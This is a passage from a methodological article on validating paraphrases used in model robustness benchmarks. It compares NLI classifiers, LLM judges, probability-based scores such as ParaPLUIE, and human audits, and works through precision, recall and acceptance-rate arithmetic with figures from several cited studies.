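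This conversion doesn't remove ambiguity, however. "How many states lie along Mexico's northern border?" becomes "Four states lie along Mexico's northern border", which is true if "states" means US states, so a classifier might well accept it. The model that does the conversion can also hide an error by restoring a word that the paraphrase lost, as in "Four US states lie along Mexico's northern border".

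### Missing context and unfamiliar formats

Some texts mean the same only in a particular context. "When did he move there?" and "When did Einstein move to Princeton?" are the same question if they follow a passage about Einstein and Princeton, but a classifier can't detect this from the two questions alone. Kuhn and colleagues make the same point about answers. "Paris." doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris" by itself, because it isn't a statement, but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

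One remedy is to put the same context before both texts, but the format matters. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) added the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" to help an MNLI classifier with short answers. The labels lowered the probability of entailment even for nearly identical answers, apparently because the classifier had not seen this format in training, so the paper stopped using them. A simple precaution is to test the classifier on exact copies first. If it doesn't find that a question entails itself in the chosen format, its other verdicts in that format can't be trusted.

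Sentence fragments probably also explain part of a result in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and paired the shortest correct answer with the longest, giving 1,000 pairs. In one pair, the short answer was "Charles Darwin." and the long one was a full sentence that said he wrote *The Origin of Species* and added that he published it in 1859. The classifier's probability of entailment, averaged over both directions, was only 0.291. The researchers attribute the low score to the extra detail, which the short answer doesn't entail.

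Extra detail in the long answers can't fully explain the low average, because it only stops the short answers from entailing the long ones. If every long answer had clearly entailed the short one, the average would have been about 0.5 even with no entailment in the other direction. An average of 0.291 means that the long answers entailed the short ones with an average probability of at most 0.58, although the short answers contained nothing that the long ones lacked. A likely reason is that a short answer like "Charles Darwin." is not a sentence.

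For a paraphrase check, though, extra detail is often a good reason to reject. Researchers who study uncertainty want "Charles Darwin." and the longer sentence to count as the same answer, but a tester who adds "who published it in 1859" to a question gives the target model a hint. An error rate from research on answers can therefore include verdicts that would be correct for paraphrases.

### Long texts

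Classifiers accept a limited number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The software normally cuts off the rest and carries on. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) limited each pair in some runs to 100 tokens, shortening the longer text first. That leaves about 35 words per text, which is enough for short answers, but a maths problem is often longer and usually ends with the question. If the software cuts the ends of both versions, the classifier compares two descriptions of the situation without the question. A paraphrase could then pass even if it changed the question from the number of eggs to the cost.

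The check could also make the opposite error and reject a good paraphrase. The code on the *bart-large-mnli* page shortens only the premise, so with a very long original, the classifier would compare a complete candidate with an original that has lost its ending. The shortened original no longer entails the candidate. A tester can prevent both errors by counting tokens before the run and, if a text is too long, switching to a classifier built for longer inputs, such as the one in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026).

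More room doesn't solve every problem, because a long passage makes many claims and two passages may agree on only some of them, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. They had GPT-4 split 21 biographies into 150 claims, then read the splits and agreed with all of them. A tester could split a long prompt and its candidate paraphrase the same way, then check that the candidate entails each claim in the original and that the original entails each claim in the candidate. A dropped condition would then fail its own comparison, whereas it might hardly affect the score in a single comparison of the full texts.

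### Numbers and units

"The trail is 1,500 metres long" and "The trail is 1.5 kilometres long" entail each other. Changing one word in the first sentence, "metres" to "kilometres", makes them contradict each other. A classifier can get such pairs right only if it has learned to convert units or was trained on very similar pairs.

There is little direct evidence on how well current classifiers do this. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) comes closest, but it tested large language models on mathematical statements. One test was whether the models recognised that a statement entails itself. One model got one of 180 pairs wrong, labelling it neutral even though its explanation described the two statements as identical. That error rate is very low, but this is the easiest possible task, and the result gives no information about units.

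Ordinary code can do most of this work by extracting every number and unit from both texts, converting them to a common form and rejecting the paraphrase if they differ. The code will sometimes reject a valid paraphrase, such as one that says "a dozen" instead of "12", if it lacks that conversion. To find out whether the classifier needs this extra check, a tester can take paraphrases that people have approved, change one number in each and count how many the classifier still accepts.

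### Shared words

High overlap between two texts can mislead a classifier. *Math Natural Language Inference* cites earlier findings that some systems had learned accidental patterns in MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI, instead of logical relations. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set to expose three such shortcuts. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes it as 30,000 examples made from templates, with two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

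A model that relies on lexical overlap treats a hypothesis as entailed if all its words appear in the premise. A model that uses the subsequence shortcut does this if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and one that uses the constituent shortcut does it if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical part of the premise. The examples below are invented.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
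|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The judge thanked the lawyer. | The lawyer thanked the judge. |
| Subsequence | The senator near the judge resigned. | The judge resigned. |
| Constituent | If the bank failed, the firm closed. | The bank failed. |

Bidirectional entailment offers some protection against the last two, because the longer sentence contains words that the shorter one lacks, so a classifier that wrongly finds entailment in one direction could still reject it in the other. It offers none against the first, where both sentences have exactly the same words and the shortcut gives the wrong answer both ways. This is a realistic danger for paraphrase tests. For example, a generator that tries to turn "The judge thanked the lawyer" into the passive might write "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", which reverses who thanked whom. In Chataigner and colleagues' study, changes of voice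 were among the kinds of rewording that most often altered the meaning.

Researchers still use HANS to look for these shortcuts. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, used it to test a classifier built from Llama-2 7B. But HANS is old and public, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with its templates. A tester can learn more by swapping the subject and object in some of the actual questions and checking whether the classifier detects the change.

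Classifiers can also be sensitive to wording. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) introduced PaRTE, a set of 1,126 pairs of entailment problems in which one problem is a paraphrase of the other. The models tested changed their predictions on 8 to 16% of the paraphrased problems. These models are now old, so the figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current classifiers. But a paraphrase check needs a classifier that is stable under rewording, which is the same property the check is supposed to help measure in the target model. Without that stability, the classifier can give different verdicts on two equally good paraphrases, and it may reject those with unusual wording, which are the most useful for the test.

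### Asking a language model about entailment

Some researchers use a general-purpose language model for the entailment test because their texts aren't complete sentences. In one experiment, Ilia and Aziz studied how models continue an unfinished passage, so the texts they compared broke off mid-sentence. NLI classifiers are trained on complete sentences, so the researchers instead prompted Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter language model, to output only "True" or "False" for whether one string entailed the other. The same reasoning applies to prompts made up of keywords, headings or half-finished sentences.

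Another of their experiments compares the two approaches on complete sentences. Four models answered questions about short passages, and one author judged whether each answer was adequate. Several checks then took the passage as the premise and a sentence made from the question and answer as the hypothesis. The DeBERTa classifier accepted an answer if entailment was more probable than neutral and contradiction together. The table gives the range across the four models, with 500 hand-labelled answers per model.

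| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.30 to 0.36 |
| RoBERTa classifier, trained on deliberately difficult pairs | 0.57 to 0.73 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B, asked for one of three labels | 0.46 to 0.69 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B, asked for true or false | 0.64 to 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.64 |

The DeBERTa classifier missed about two thirds of the adequate answers. When prompted to answer true or false, Mistral 7B found nearly twice as many as DeBERTa, with only slightly lower precision. When given three labels to choose from, it found fewer and had lower precision.

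The classifiers' recall is low partly because an answer can be adequate without following strictly from the passage, and because the annotator also accepted answers that were only partly complete. These numbers therefore don't measure how well a classifier recognises paraphrases. But all four checks were scored against the same labels, and the difference between them suggests that small classifiers are especially likely to reject good texts when one side of the comparison is a whole passage.

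When a language model does the checking, the prompt doesn't have to mention entailment. Ilia and Aziz asked Mistral Nemo whether an answer was plausible given the passage, and recall rose to between 0.71 and 0.80, with precision between 0.66 and 0.76.

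## Checking with an LLM judge

An LLM judge applies the criterion described in its prompt, such as whether two questions have the same answer or whether two instructions describe the same task. Entailment classifiers are not trained on quite these criteria. If the prompt is vague, however, the model has to choose the criterion itself. For example, "Do these two questions mean the same?" doesn't specify how to treat tone, presuppositions or small missing details, so two judges can reach different verdicts without either being wrong.

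### What each clause of the prompt does

A stricter prompt defines equivalence in several clauses, each meant to catch a different error. Each row of the table shows a clause and a candidate paraphrase that should fail because of it.

| Clause | Error it should catch | Original | Candidate to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same intent | It asks for something else | How many US states border Mexico? | Which US states border Mexico? |
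| No added constraints | It is narrower | Name a novel by Toni Morrison. | Name a prizewinning novel by Toni Morrison. |
| No removed constraints | It is broader | Name a French river longer than 500 km. | Name a long French river. |
| Same assumptions | It takes something new for granted | Does Ana smoke? | Does Ana still smoke? |
| Same correct answer | A small change alters the result | How many US states border Mexico? | How many states lie along Mexico's northern border? |
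| Reply only "yes" or "no" | The judge's reply is hard for software to read | (any) | (any) |

The clauses overlap, so a judge that misses the dropped "US" when it looks for removed constraints may still catch it when it compares the answers. The answer clause can't replace the others, because a different question, such as one about the number of faces on Mount Rushmore, can also have the answer "four". It also depends on the judge's ability, since a judge that can't solve a maths problem may not notice that a rewording has changed the solution.

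The last clause restricts the format of the reply. It prevents answers like "Mostly, although the tone differs", which a simple program might count as a yes. But it also keeps the judge from working through a difficult pair in writing before it decides. A tester can instead allow a short explanation and require the verdict in a fixed format at the end.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) print the prompts for both their generator and their judge in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*. They ranked 20 models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and wanted four paraphrases of each question in addition to the original. They prompted GPT-5.2 to write the paraphrases in the same language as the original, preserve its intent, constraints, numbers, names and requirements, and not answer the question. A judge then marked each candidate YES or NO, and the researchers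 kept only those marked YES.

Their judge's prompt defines equivalence as the same intent, the same constraints, no added or removed requirements, and the same meaning. The first three parts give the judge something specific to check, but the fourth mostly restates the question. The generator's prompt mentions numbers and names, but the judge's definition doesn't, even though the judge has to detect changes to them. The definition also omits assumptions and answers. Leaving out answers makes sense for MT-Bench, where many tasks involve creative writing or role-play and have no single correct answer. For a benchmark of factual or mathematical questions, the tester should add a requirement that the answer stay the same.

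The judge also receives all the candidates for a question in one prompt and returns a list of verdicts. This saves money because the instructions and the original appear only once. But a mediocre candidate may look good next to a bad one, so a verdict could depend on the other candidates in the list. Judging each candidate against the original in a separate prompt avoids this.

The order of the two texts can also affect the verdict. In another part of the study, Huang and colleagues used a small model, M-Prometheus-14B, to pick the better of two answers. They ran it twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and kept the verdict only if both runs agreed. An equivalence check can also be run twice, with the original and the candidate swapped, and accept the pair only if both verdicts are yes.

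### What a bare yes or no leaves out

A yes or no is easy to count, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 for one candidate and 0.99 for another will normally print "yes" for both, so the tester can't demand more certainty or pick out the borderline pairs for people to read. Asking the same question ten times with randomness on and counting the yeses would recover some of this information, but it costs ten times as much.

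A single verdict also doesn't show which clause the candidate failed. Asking about each clause separately would show this, and the tester might learn that a generator mostly drops constraints and seldom adds them. The extra calls are worth making while developing the generator's prompt, but probably not for the full set of candidates.

### A score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No"

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it writes one, so a tester can read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025), in *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, turned them into a score called ParaPLUIE. It is the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No":

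score = ln(p(Yes) / p(No))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "Yes" and 0.10 to "No", the ratio is 9 and the score is ln 9, or about 2.2. Swapping the two probabilities gives a score of about −2.2.

| p(Yes) | p(No) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.2 |

Zero is the natural threshold because the model assigns "Yes" a higher probability than "No" only when the score is above zero. A tester who wants fewer false acceptances can raise the threshold to 2.2, which requires "Yes" to be at least nine times as likely as "No".

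The score can also come from the model's loss, a standard output of language-model software that measures how improbable the model finds a text, averaged over its tokens. The tester calculates the loss once for the prompt followed by "Yes" and once for the prompt followed by "No". For a prompt of T tokens, the score is then

score = (T + 1) × (loss with "No" − loss with "Yes")

Suppose the prompt has 199 tokens and the losses are 2.0115 with "No" and 2.0005 with "Yes". The difference is 0.0110, and multiplying it by 200 gives 2.2 again. This works because the prompt contributes equally to both losses and cancels out. The software mustn't round the losses, because rounding these two to even one decimal place would give a score of zero.

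The method works only if "Yes" and "No" are each a single token for the model. The tester also needs access to their probabilities, which a downloadable model provides but a commercial service may not. The ratio also leaves out every other reply. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.009 and "No" 0.001, the score is still 2.2, although the model was almost certain to write something else. A tester should therefore check that the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. The score can also change when the two sentences swap places, so here too it helps to run both orders.

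The 2025 paper compared ParaPLUIE with older measures on two well-known datasets and three small new ones, created partly to avoid pairs the model might have seen in training. ParaPLUIE was better at ranking pairs by closeness of meaning and depended much less on shared wording.

### How the score compares with a plain yes or no

Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *-PLUIE*, extended the method to other tasks by changing the prompt, and compared it with plain yes-or-no replies from the same models. One test used French sentences in which people had replaced words with synonyms or paronyms (words that look or sound similar but have different meanings, like "eminent" and "imminent" in English). About a third of the pairs were paraphrases. The table shows the results with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Fr-PLUIE uses a French version of the original prompt. BLEU, like ROUGE-L, scores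 overlap in wording.

| Check | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaPLUIE | 0 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| ParaPLUIE | −7.47 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Fr-PLUIE | 0 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fr-PLUIE | −7.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Plain yes or no | none | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| BLEU | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

When the researchers chose the cutoff with the highest F1, BERTScore and BLEU did no better than accepting every pair. This is an extreme case of a weakness in similarity scores, which can stay high when a single word is wrong because the rest of the sentence is identical.

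At a threshold of zero, ParaPLUIE performed almost exactly like a plain yes or no. This is expected, because the more likely of the two words is usually the one the model would have written. The advantage of the score is its adjustable threshold. Lowering it to −7.47 raised recall from 0.49 to 0.73 and lowered precision from 0.66 to 0.57. The difference between the two thresholds is large for a paraphrase check, although Lemesle and colleagues call it minimal. They chose the lower threshold on the same pairs they used to measure the results, so the gain would probably be smaller on new pairs.

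A threshold of −7.47 accepts a pair even when the model gives "No" about 1,750 times the probability of "Yes". If that is the best threshold by F1, the probabilities can't be read as the chance that a pair is valid, though they may still rank the pairs usefully. A tester who cares most about precision would want a higher threshold than the one that maximizes F1, because F1 gives equal weight to recall.

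A second test used translations from English into Nile, a formal language for computer-network policies. People had rated the translations, and the check had to separate the good ones from the bad. A plain yes or no had a slightly higher F1 (0.87 with Phi-4 and 0.88 with Llama 3 70B) than ParaPLUIE or its adapted version had at any threshold. ParaPLUIE with Llama at a threshold of zero had the highest precision among the LLM checks, 0.89. With Phi-4, recall at a threshold of zero rose from 0.63 to 0.85 when the prompt was changed to describe network policies.

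ParaPLUIE's clearest advantage in the 2026 paper is speed. On the French pairs, Phi-4 took 3.5 minutes with ParaPLUIE and 23 minutes with plain yes-or-no replies on the same hardware. Llama 3 70B took 14 and 48 minutes. But ParaPLUIE needs about as much computation as writing one token, so a judge limited to a one-token reply should be nearly as fast. The yes-or-no runs were probably slower because the models wrote longer replies.

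### A grade on a scale

Some researchers ask the judge for a grade instead. Frank and Afli (2025) used grades from 0 to 5 to build *PTEB*, a benchmark for embedding models such as Sentence-BERT. A language model writes new paraphrases of existing test data for each run, and the benchmark measures how much the embedding models' scores change.

To choose a judge, they had three language models grade the similarity of sentence pairs from nine English datasets that people had already rated. They compared the models' grades with the human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation. Gemma 3 27B had the highest average correlation, 0.83, followed by Qwen3 32B at 0.81 and GPT-OSS 20B at 0.80. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma did almost as well as the 27-billion one, but the correlation dropped to 0.73 for the 4-billion version and 0.33 for the 1-billion version.

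This is a sensible way to choose a judge without new human ratings, but rank correlation doesn't show whether one judge consistently grades higher than another, since both can put the pairs in the same order. The pairs also range from unrelated sentences to identical ones, so a judge can get a high correlation mainly by separating related pairs from unrelated ones. A paraphrase check has to make a finer distinction, between sentences that mean the same thing and sentences that mean nearly the same thing.

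Gemma then graded paraphrases from all three models. Edit distance here counts whole words.

| Generator | Average grade | Seconds per text | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.44 | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.39 | 5.35 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.26 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

Frank and Afli chose Gemma as the generator because it was the fastest and changed the most words, and its paraphrases scored only slightly lower on similarity. But the hand audit in *InfiniteScienceGym* found that 96% of GPT-OSS 20B's paraphrases kept their meaning, compared with 62% of Gemma 3 27B's. The audit used different texts, so its percentages don't necessarily apply to PTEB. Still, readers couldn't tell from a 0.18-point gap in similarity on a five-point scale that the two generators might differ as much as the audit found.

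Since Gemma had graded its own paraphrases, the researchers had other models grade them too. GPT-OSS gave an average of 4.68, Qwen3 gave 4.52, and Mistral Small 3.2, which had played no part in the earlier steps, gave 4.22. All four judges rated the paraphrases as highly similar to the originals. But their averages for the same paraphrases differed by up to 0.46, more than twice the gap between the best and worst generators under one judge. An average of 4.26 is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it, and comparing averages from different judges can be misleading.

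Even with a perfect judge, a high average score can hide many invalid paraphrases. If 85 out of 100 paraphrases get a 5 and the other 15 are unusable and get a 0, the average is 4.25. The average is also 4.25 if 75 get a 4 and 25 get a 5, but then there may be no unusable paraphrases.

The benchmark's human ratings show this happening. Two people rated each of 50 paraphrases in eight languages, and the researchers had decided beforehand that an average of 3 was acceptable. Every language met that threshold. Hausa had the lowest average, 3.34, but 13% of its paraphrases received a 0 and only 70% reached 3. French averaged 3.78, but 16% of its paraphrases fell below 3. The English paraphrases had no human ratings, so the evidence for them comes only from LLM judges.

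These paraphrases matter because PTEB uses the judge to choose a generator and doesn't filter each new paraphrase. Across seven English tasks, the embedding models scored 2.72 points lower on average with paraphrased text. In a first comparison on one dataset, the scores of four of the five embedding models dropped most with Gemma's paraphrases. The researchers take this as a sign that larger changes in wording make the test harder. It could also mean that more of Gemma's paraphrases changed the meaning, and average grades can't show which explanation is right. It would be more useful to report the share of paraphrases below a stated grade, and a tester could reject those before running the test.

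### What an acceptance rate measures

Studies that use yes-or-no judges usually report the share of candidates that the judge accepted. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) is a typical example. The researchers studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They stopped each model partway, changed what it had written and let it continue. In one kind of change, Qwen2.5 32B reworded all the reasoning so far and was told to keep every piece of information.

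The researchers gave GPT-5.1 the problem, the original reasoning and the reworded version, and asked whether the steps were logically equivalent. In random samples of 100 per subject, it accepted 98% of the rewordings in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. After reading the discrepancies, the researchers concluded that scientific reasoning is more formulaic and so easier to reword, while mathematics and logic contain subtle details that sometimes get lost. That is plausible, but with samples this small, the true acceptance rate could be from about 93 to 99% in science and from 85 to 96% in logic.

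A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but an acceptance rate would still mix the quality of the generator with the leniency of the judge. If v is the share of candidates that are valid, r the judge's recall and f its false-acceptance rate, then

acceptance rate = v × r + (1 − v) × f

The next table applies this formula to two generators, one with 96% valid candidates and one with 62%, as in the *InfiniteScienceGym* audit. It pairs them with two hypothetical judges that both accept 95% of valid candidates. The strict judge accepts 20% of invalid candidates, and the lenient judge accepts 80%.

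| Generator | Acceptance rate, strict judge | Acceptance rate, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 96% valid | 92% | 94% |
| 62% valid | 67% | 89% |

A published rate of about 90% could therefore come from the good generator with the strict judge or from the poor one with the lenient judge. About 99% of the accepted paraphrases are valid in the first case, but only 66% in the second. Using the same judge for both generators makes the comparison fairer. But with the lenient judge, a 34-percentage-point gap in validity becomes a 5-point gap in acceptance, which could easily go undetected in a sample of 100.

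The formula also shows why a high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean the judge is accurate. A judge that answers "yes" to everything accepts 100% of paraphrases. To measure how often a judge accepts invalid paraphrases, the tester has to give it some that people know are invalid.

Even a correct verdict covers only what the criterion mentions. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, rewording cut the share of sentences in which a model doubts its own reasoning, such as "Wait, is that correct?", from 15.3% to 6.8%. The models then continued in the same confident style, and rewording lowered their accuracy more consistently than any other change in the study, including inserting false statements.

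The researchers conclude that reasoning models are sensitive to style as well as content. GPT-5.1 was probably right to accept most of the rewordings, because "Wait, is that correct?" adds no logical step. But a tester who counts expressions of doubt as content would reject the same rewordings. GPT-5.1 checked only a sample, and it rejected 7 or 8% of the rewordings in mathematics and logic. Similar errors probably remained in the rest, and they may also explain part of the drop in accuracy.

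### Where a judge does better, and what it costs

A judge's main advantage over an NLI classifier is that it can compare questions directly. The tester doesn't have to turn "Mexico borders how many US states?" into a statement first, which could hide an error. The prompt can also include the passage a question refers to, in any clear format, so the judge can work out who "he" is in "When did he move there?"

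A judge is also well suited to paraphrased instructions, because it can be prompted to check whether the same responses would satisfy both versions. An NLI classifier has no direct way to apply this criterion.

Judges can also read much longer texts than most classifiers, but they don't necessarily judge them well. In PTEB, the three judges' average correlation with human ratings was 0.83 for sentences of fewer than five words, 0.64 for texts of 20 words or more, and only 0.32 for the longest pairs in one dataset. Splitting a long prompt into separate claims or conditions, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies, may therefore also help a judge.

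The price depends mostly on how much the judge writes. Suppose a tester checks the 264,761 paraphrases in Lunardi and colleagues' study, and the instructions and the two questions take up 300 tokens per pair. The judge reads about 79 million tokens. It writes only about 265,000 tokens if each reply is one token, but 132 million if it writes 500 tokens of reasoning per pair. Commercial services usually charge several times more for each token the model writes than for each token it reads, so the reasoning would make up most of the bill. It is cheaper to ask for one-token replies first and allow reasoning only for the borderline pairs.

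An LLM judge's verdicts are harder to reproduce than a small classifier's, because a company can change or withdraw the model behind its service. Partly for this reason, Frank and Afli considered only models that anyone can download. They also kept to sizes that run on consumer hardware. Using a downloaded model fixes the version but rules out the strongest commercial models.

A new judge may also need a new threshold. With the same ParaPLUIE prompt and French pairs, the threshold that gave the highest F1 was −7.47 for Phi-4 and −11.91 for Llama 3 70B. Keeping the old threshold after replacing the model could make the check much stricter or more lenient. Running every new version of the judge on a fixed set of pairs with known answers would reveal such a shift.

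For most robustness tests, the simplest protection is to publish the accepted paraphrases along with the prompt, the model version and the verdicts. Other researchers can then test new models on the same wordings without rerunning the judge, and they can correct any mistakes they find. PTEB instead generates new paraphrases for every run so that developers can't tune their models to a fixed test. As a result, each run can contain invalid paraphrases that nobody has seen.

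## Testing a check against human judgement

To find out how often a check is wrong, people have to judge a sample of the candidate paraphrases themselves and compare their judgements with the check's results. This audit estimates the check's precision, recall and false-acceptance rate.

### Designing an audit

The annotators need the same written criterion as the check. If the judge's prompt forbids added details and the annotators' instructions don't mention them, some disagreements will come from the difference in instructions rather than from mistakes by the judge.

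The tester mixes a random sample of accepted candidates with a random sample of rejected ones and hides the check's verdicts from the annotators, who might read a pair less critically if they knew a model had accepted it. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, reports a similar audit. Native speakers of four languages each judged 100 pairs of possible paraphrases, including some that had failed the study's automatic thresholds. The researchers shuffled the pairs and the order of the two sentences within each pair. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of how LLM judges compare answers, the annotators also didn't know which label the researchers expected.

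At least two people, and preferably three, should label each pair independently. A rule chosen in advance, such as a majority vote, settles their disagreements. Including a few pairs with an obvious answer also helps, since an annotator who gets those wrong probably isn't reading carefully.

Each estimate needs a margin of error. If 368 of 400 accepted pairs turn out to be valid, the estimated precision is 92%, and the usual 95% margin is

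1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) = 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. The true precision is then probably between 89.3 and 94.7%. With only 100 pairs, the margin would be 5.3 points.

This formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but five rewordings of one question are not, because an ambiguous word in the original can spoil all five. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had this kind of problem when it used an automatic judge to find similar comments by different reviewers of the same scientific paper. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, recalculated the result each time and took the margin from the spread. A tester can resample whole questions in the same way.

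### Why the audit must include rejected pairs

An invented example, which the next three sections also use, shows what an audit misses if it covers only accepted pairs. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates, 800 valid and 200 invalid. An LLM judge accepts 95% of the valid candidates and 40% of the invalid ones. An NLI check accepts 80% of the valid candidates and 20% of the invalid ones.

| Invented example | LLM judge | NLI check |
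|---|---|---|
| Valid candidates accepted | 760 | 640 |
| Invalid candidates accepted | 80 | 40 |
| Valid candidates rejected | 40 | 160 |
| Invalid candidates rejected | 120 | 160 |
| Acceptance rate | 84% | 68% |
| Precision | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-acceptance rate | 40% | 20% |

Someone who read only the accepted pairs could tell that the NLI check has the higher precision, but not that it rejected 160 valid paraphrases, four times as many as the judge. A much stricter check that accepted only 64 valid and 4 invalid candidates would have the same precision, 94.1%, but a recall of only 8%. The annotators for Faghih and colleagues read only accepted pairs, so we can't tell from their labels how many valid paraphrases the check in that study rejected.

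When the audit includes both groups, the tester has to weight the results by the acceptance rate. Suppose annotators read 200 pairs that the LLM judge accepted and 200 that it rejected. They would find about 181 valid pairs in the first group and 50 in the second. Simply pooling them gives a recall of 181 / 231, or 78%, when the true figure is 95%. The pooled figure is too low because rejected pairs make up half the sample but only 16% of the candidates. The correct calculation multiplies the valid share in each group by that group's share of all candidates:

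recall = (0.84 × 0.905) / (0.84 × 0.905 + 0.16 × 0.25) = 0.95

The false-acceptance rate is harder to estimate because a good generator produces few invalid candidates. In a large batch with the same proportions, an audit of 400 accepted and 100 rejected pairs would narrow the judge's recall to about 93–97%, but its false-acceptance rate only to about 32–48%. A tester can narrow the second range by adding pairs that are invalid by design, such as questions with a condition removed. These errors may be easier to detect than the generator's own, so it is best to report results for the two kinds separately.

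Having few invalid pairs also makes high agreement easy to misread. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how models react to altered prompts, used GPT-5 to check whether 2,400 altered prompts kept their meaning. GPT-5 flagged only five, which suggests that 99.8% did. On a subset that people also labelled, GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. If GPT-5 accepted nearly every prompt in this subset too, almost all the disagreements would be prompts that people rejected. The true share of prompts that kept their meaning would then be closer to 94%, and GPT-5 would have missed most of the failures.

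### A test on deliberately difficult pairs

In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested two judges on much harder candidates. They were searching for rewordings that made a model fail to find the right object in an image. Such a search is likely to turn up many rewordings that change the request, so they needed a good check. They labelled 310 pairs themselves, discussed the unclear ones and compared their labels with the judges' verdicts.

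With the plain prompt, the LLM answers yes or no. The detailed prompt includes ten worked examples, and the LLM gives a grade from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counts as acceptance. The filters reject any candidate that changes capital letters or final punctuation, or whose embedding similarity to the original is below 0.825. The published precision and recall imply that 111 of the 310 pairs were valid, and the last column uses that number.

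| Judge | Prompt | Filters | Precision | Recall | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | plain | no | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | detailed | no | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | detailed | yes | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | plain | no | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | plain | yes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

Accepting every pair would have given a precision of 0.36, so Qwen3 with the plain prompt did only a little better than no check. The detailed prompt helped somewhat and the filters helped more. Another version of the prompt, which defined all five grades instead of only the best and worst, left Qwen3's precision at 0.48.

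Some of these errors have nothing to do with meaning. The researchers counted a paraphrase as invalid if it changed capitalisation or final punctuation, because some of the original requests were full sentences and others were fragments. A judge that accepts "A person is calling someone." as a paraphrase of "a person is calling someone" therefore makes an error, even though the two mean the same thing. The paper gives only the combined effect of the two filters, so it is unclear how much of the gain from 0.53 to 0.67 came from catching changes in meaning.

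Other errors were more serious. One paraphrase replaced "the sauce" with a description of a somewhat fluid component that was neither the main ingredient nor the garnish. That could equally mean oil or dressing, but according to Zinkovich and colleagues, language models rate such descriptions as valid.

The sample also affects the numbers. It consisted of 210 pairs that a judge had graded 5, 50 graded 4 and 50 graded 3, and the researchers deliberately included 60 very long rewordings. It contained no pairs graded 1 or 2, so any valid paraphrases with those grades didn't count against recall. The researchers also chose the similarity cutoff on the same 310 pairs, which probably makes the filtered results look slightly better than they would on new pairs. The figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary paraphrases, but they show that a capable judge can accept more than half of the invalid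 candidates when the candidates are difficult.

Zinkovich and colleagues chose Qwen3 with the detailed prompt and both filters because it had the highest F1. For a robustness test, Nemotron with the filters might be better. It would discard 40% of valid paraphrases, but only a fifth of the paraphrases it accepted would be invalid, compared with a third for Qwen3. Generating more candidates can make up for the lower recall, as long as the check doesn't mainly discard unusual wordings.

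### How the dataset and the prompt change the errors

In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) assembled ten datasets to test whether models recognise paraphrases. They gave Llama 3 8B three versions of a short yes-or-no prompt, identical except for whether they asked if two sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content".

Five of the datasets contain only non-paraphrases, such as pairs that NLI annotators labelled neutral or contradictory. Two contain only paraphrases, one taken from guidelines for annotating sentence meaning and the other from news texts rewritten for different reading levels. The last column of the table covers 338 pairs from STS-B, a dataset in which people rated the similarity of sentences from 0 to 5. These pairs were rated 4 or higher, and two annotators decided which were true paraphrases.

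| Wording of the prompt | False-acceptance rate on non-paraphrases | Recall on paraphrases | Wrong verdicts on very similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 9.3% | 88% | 56% |
| "semantically equivalent" | 1.2% | 59% | 38% |
| "expressing the same content" | 1.6% | 64% | 42% |

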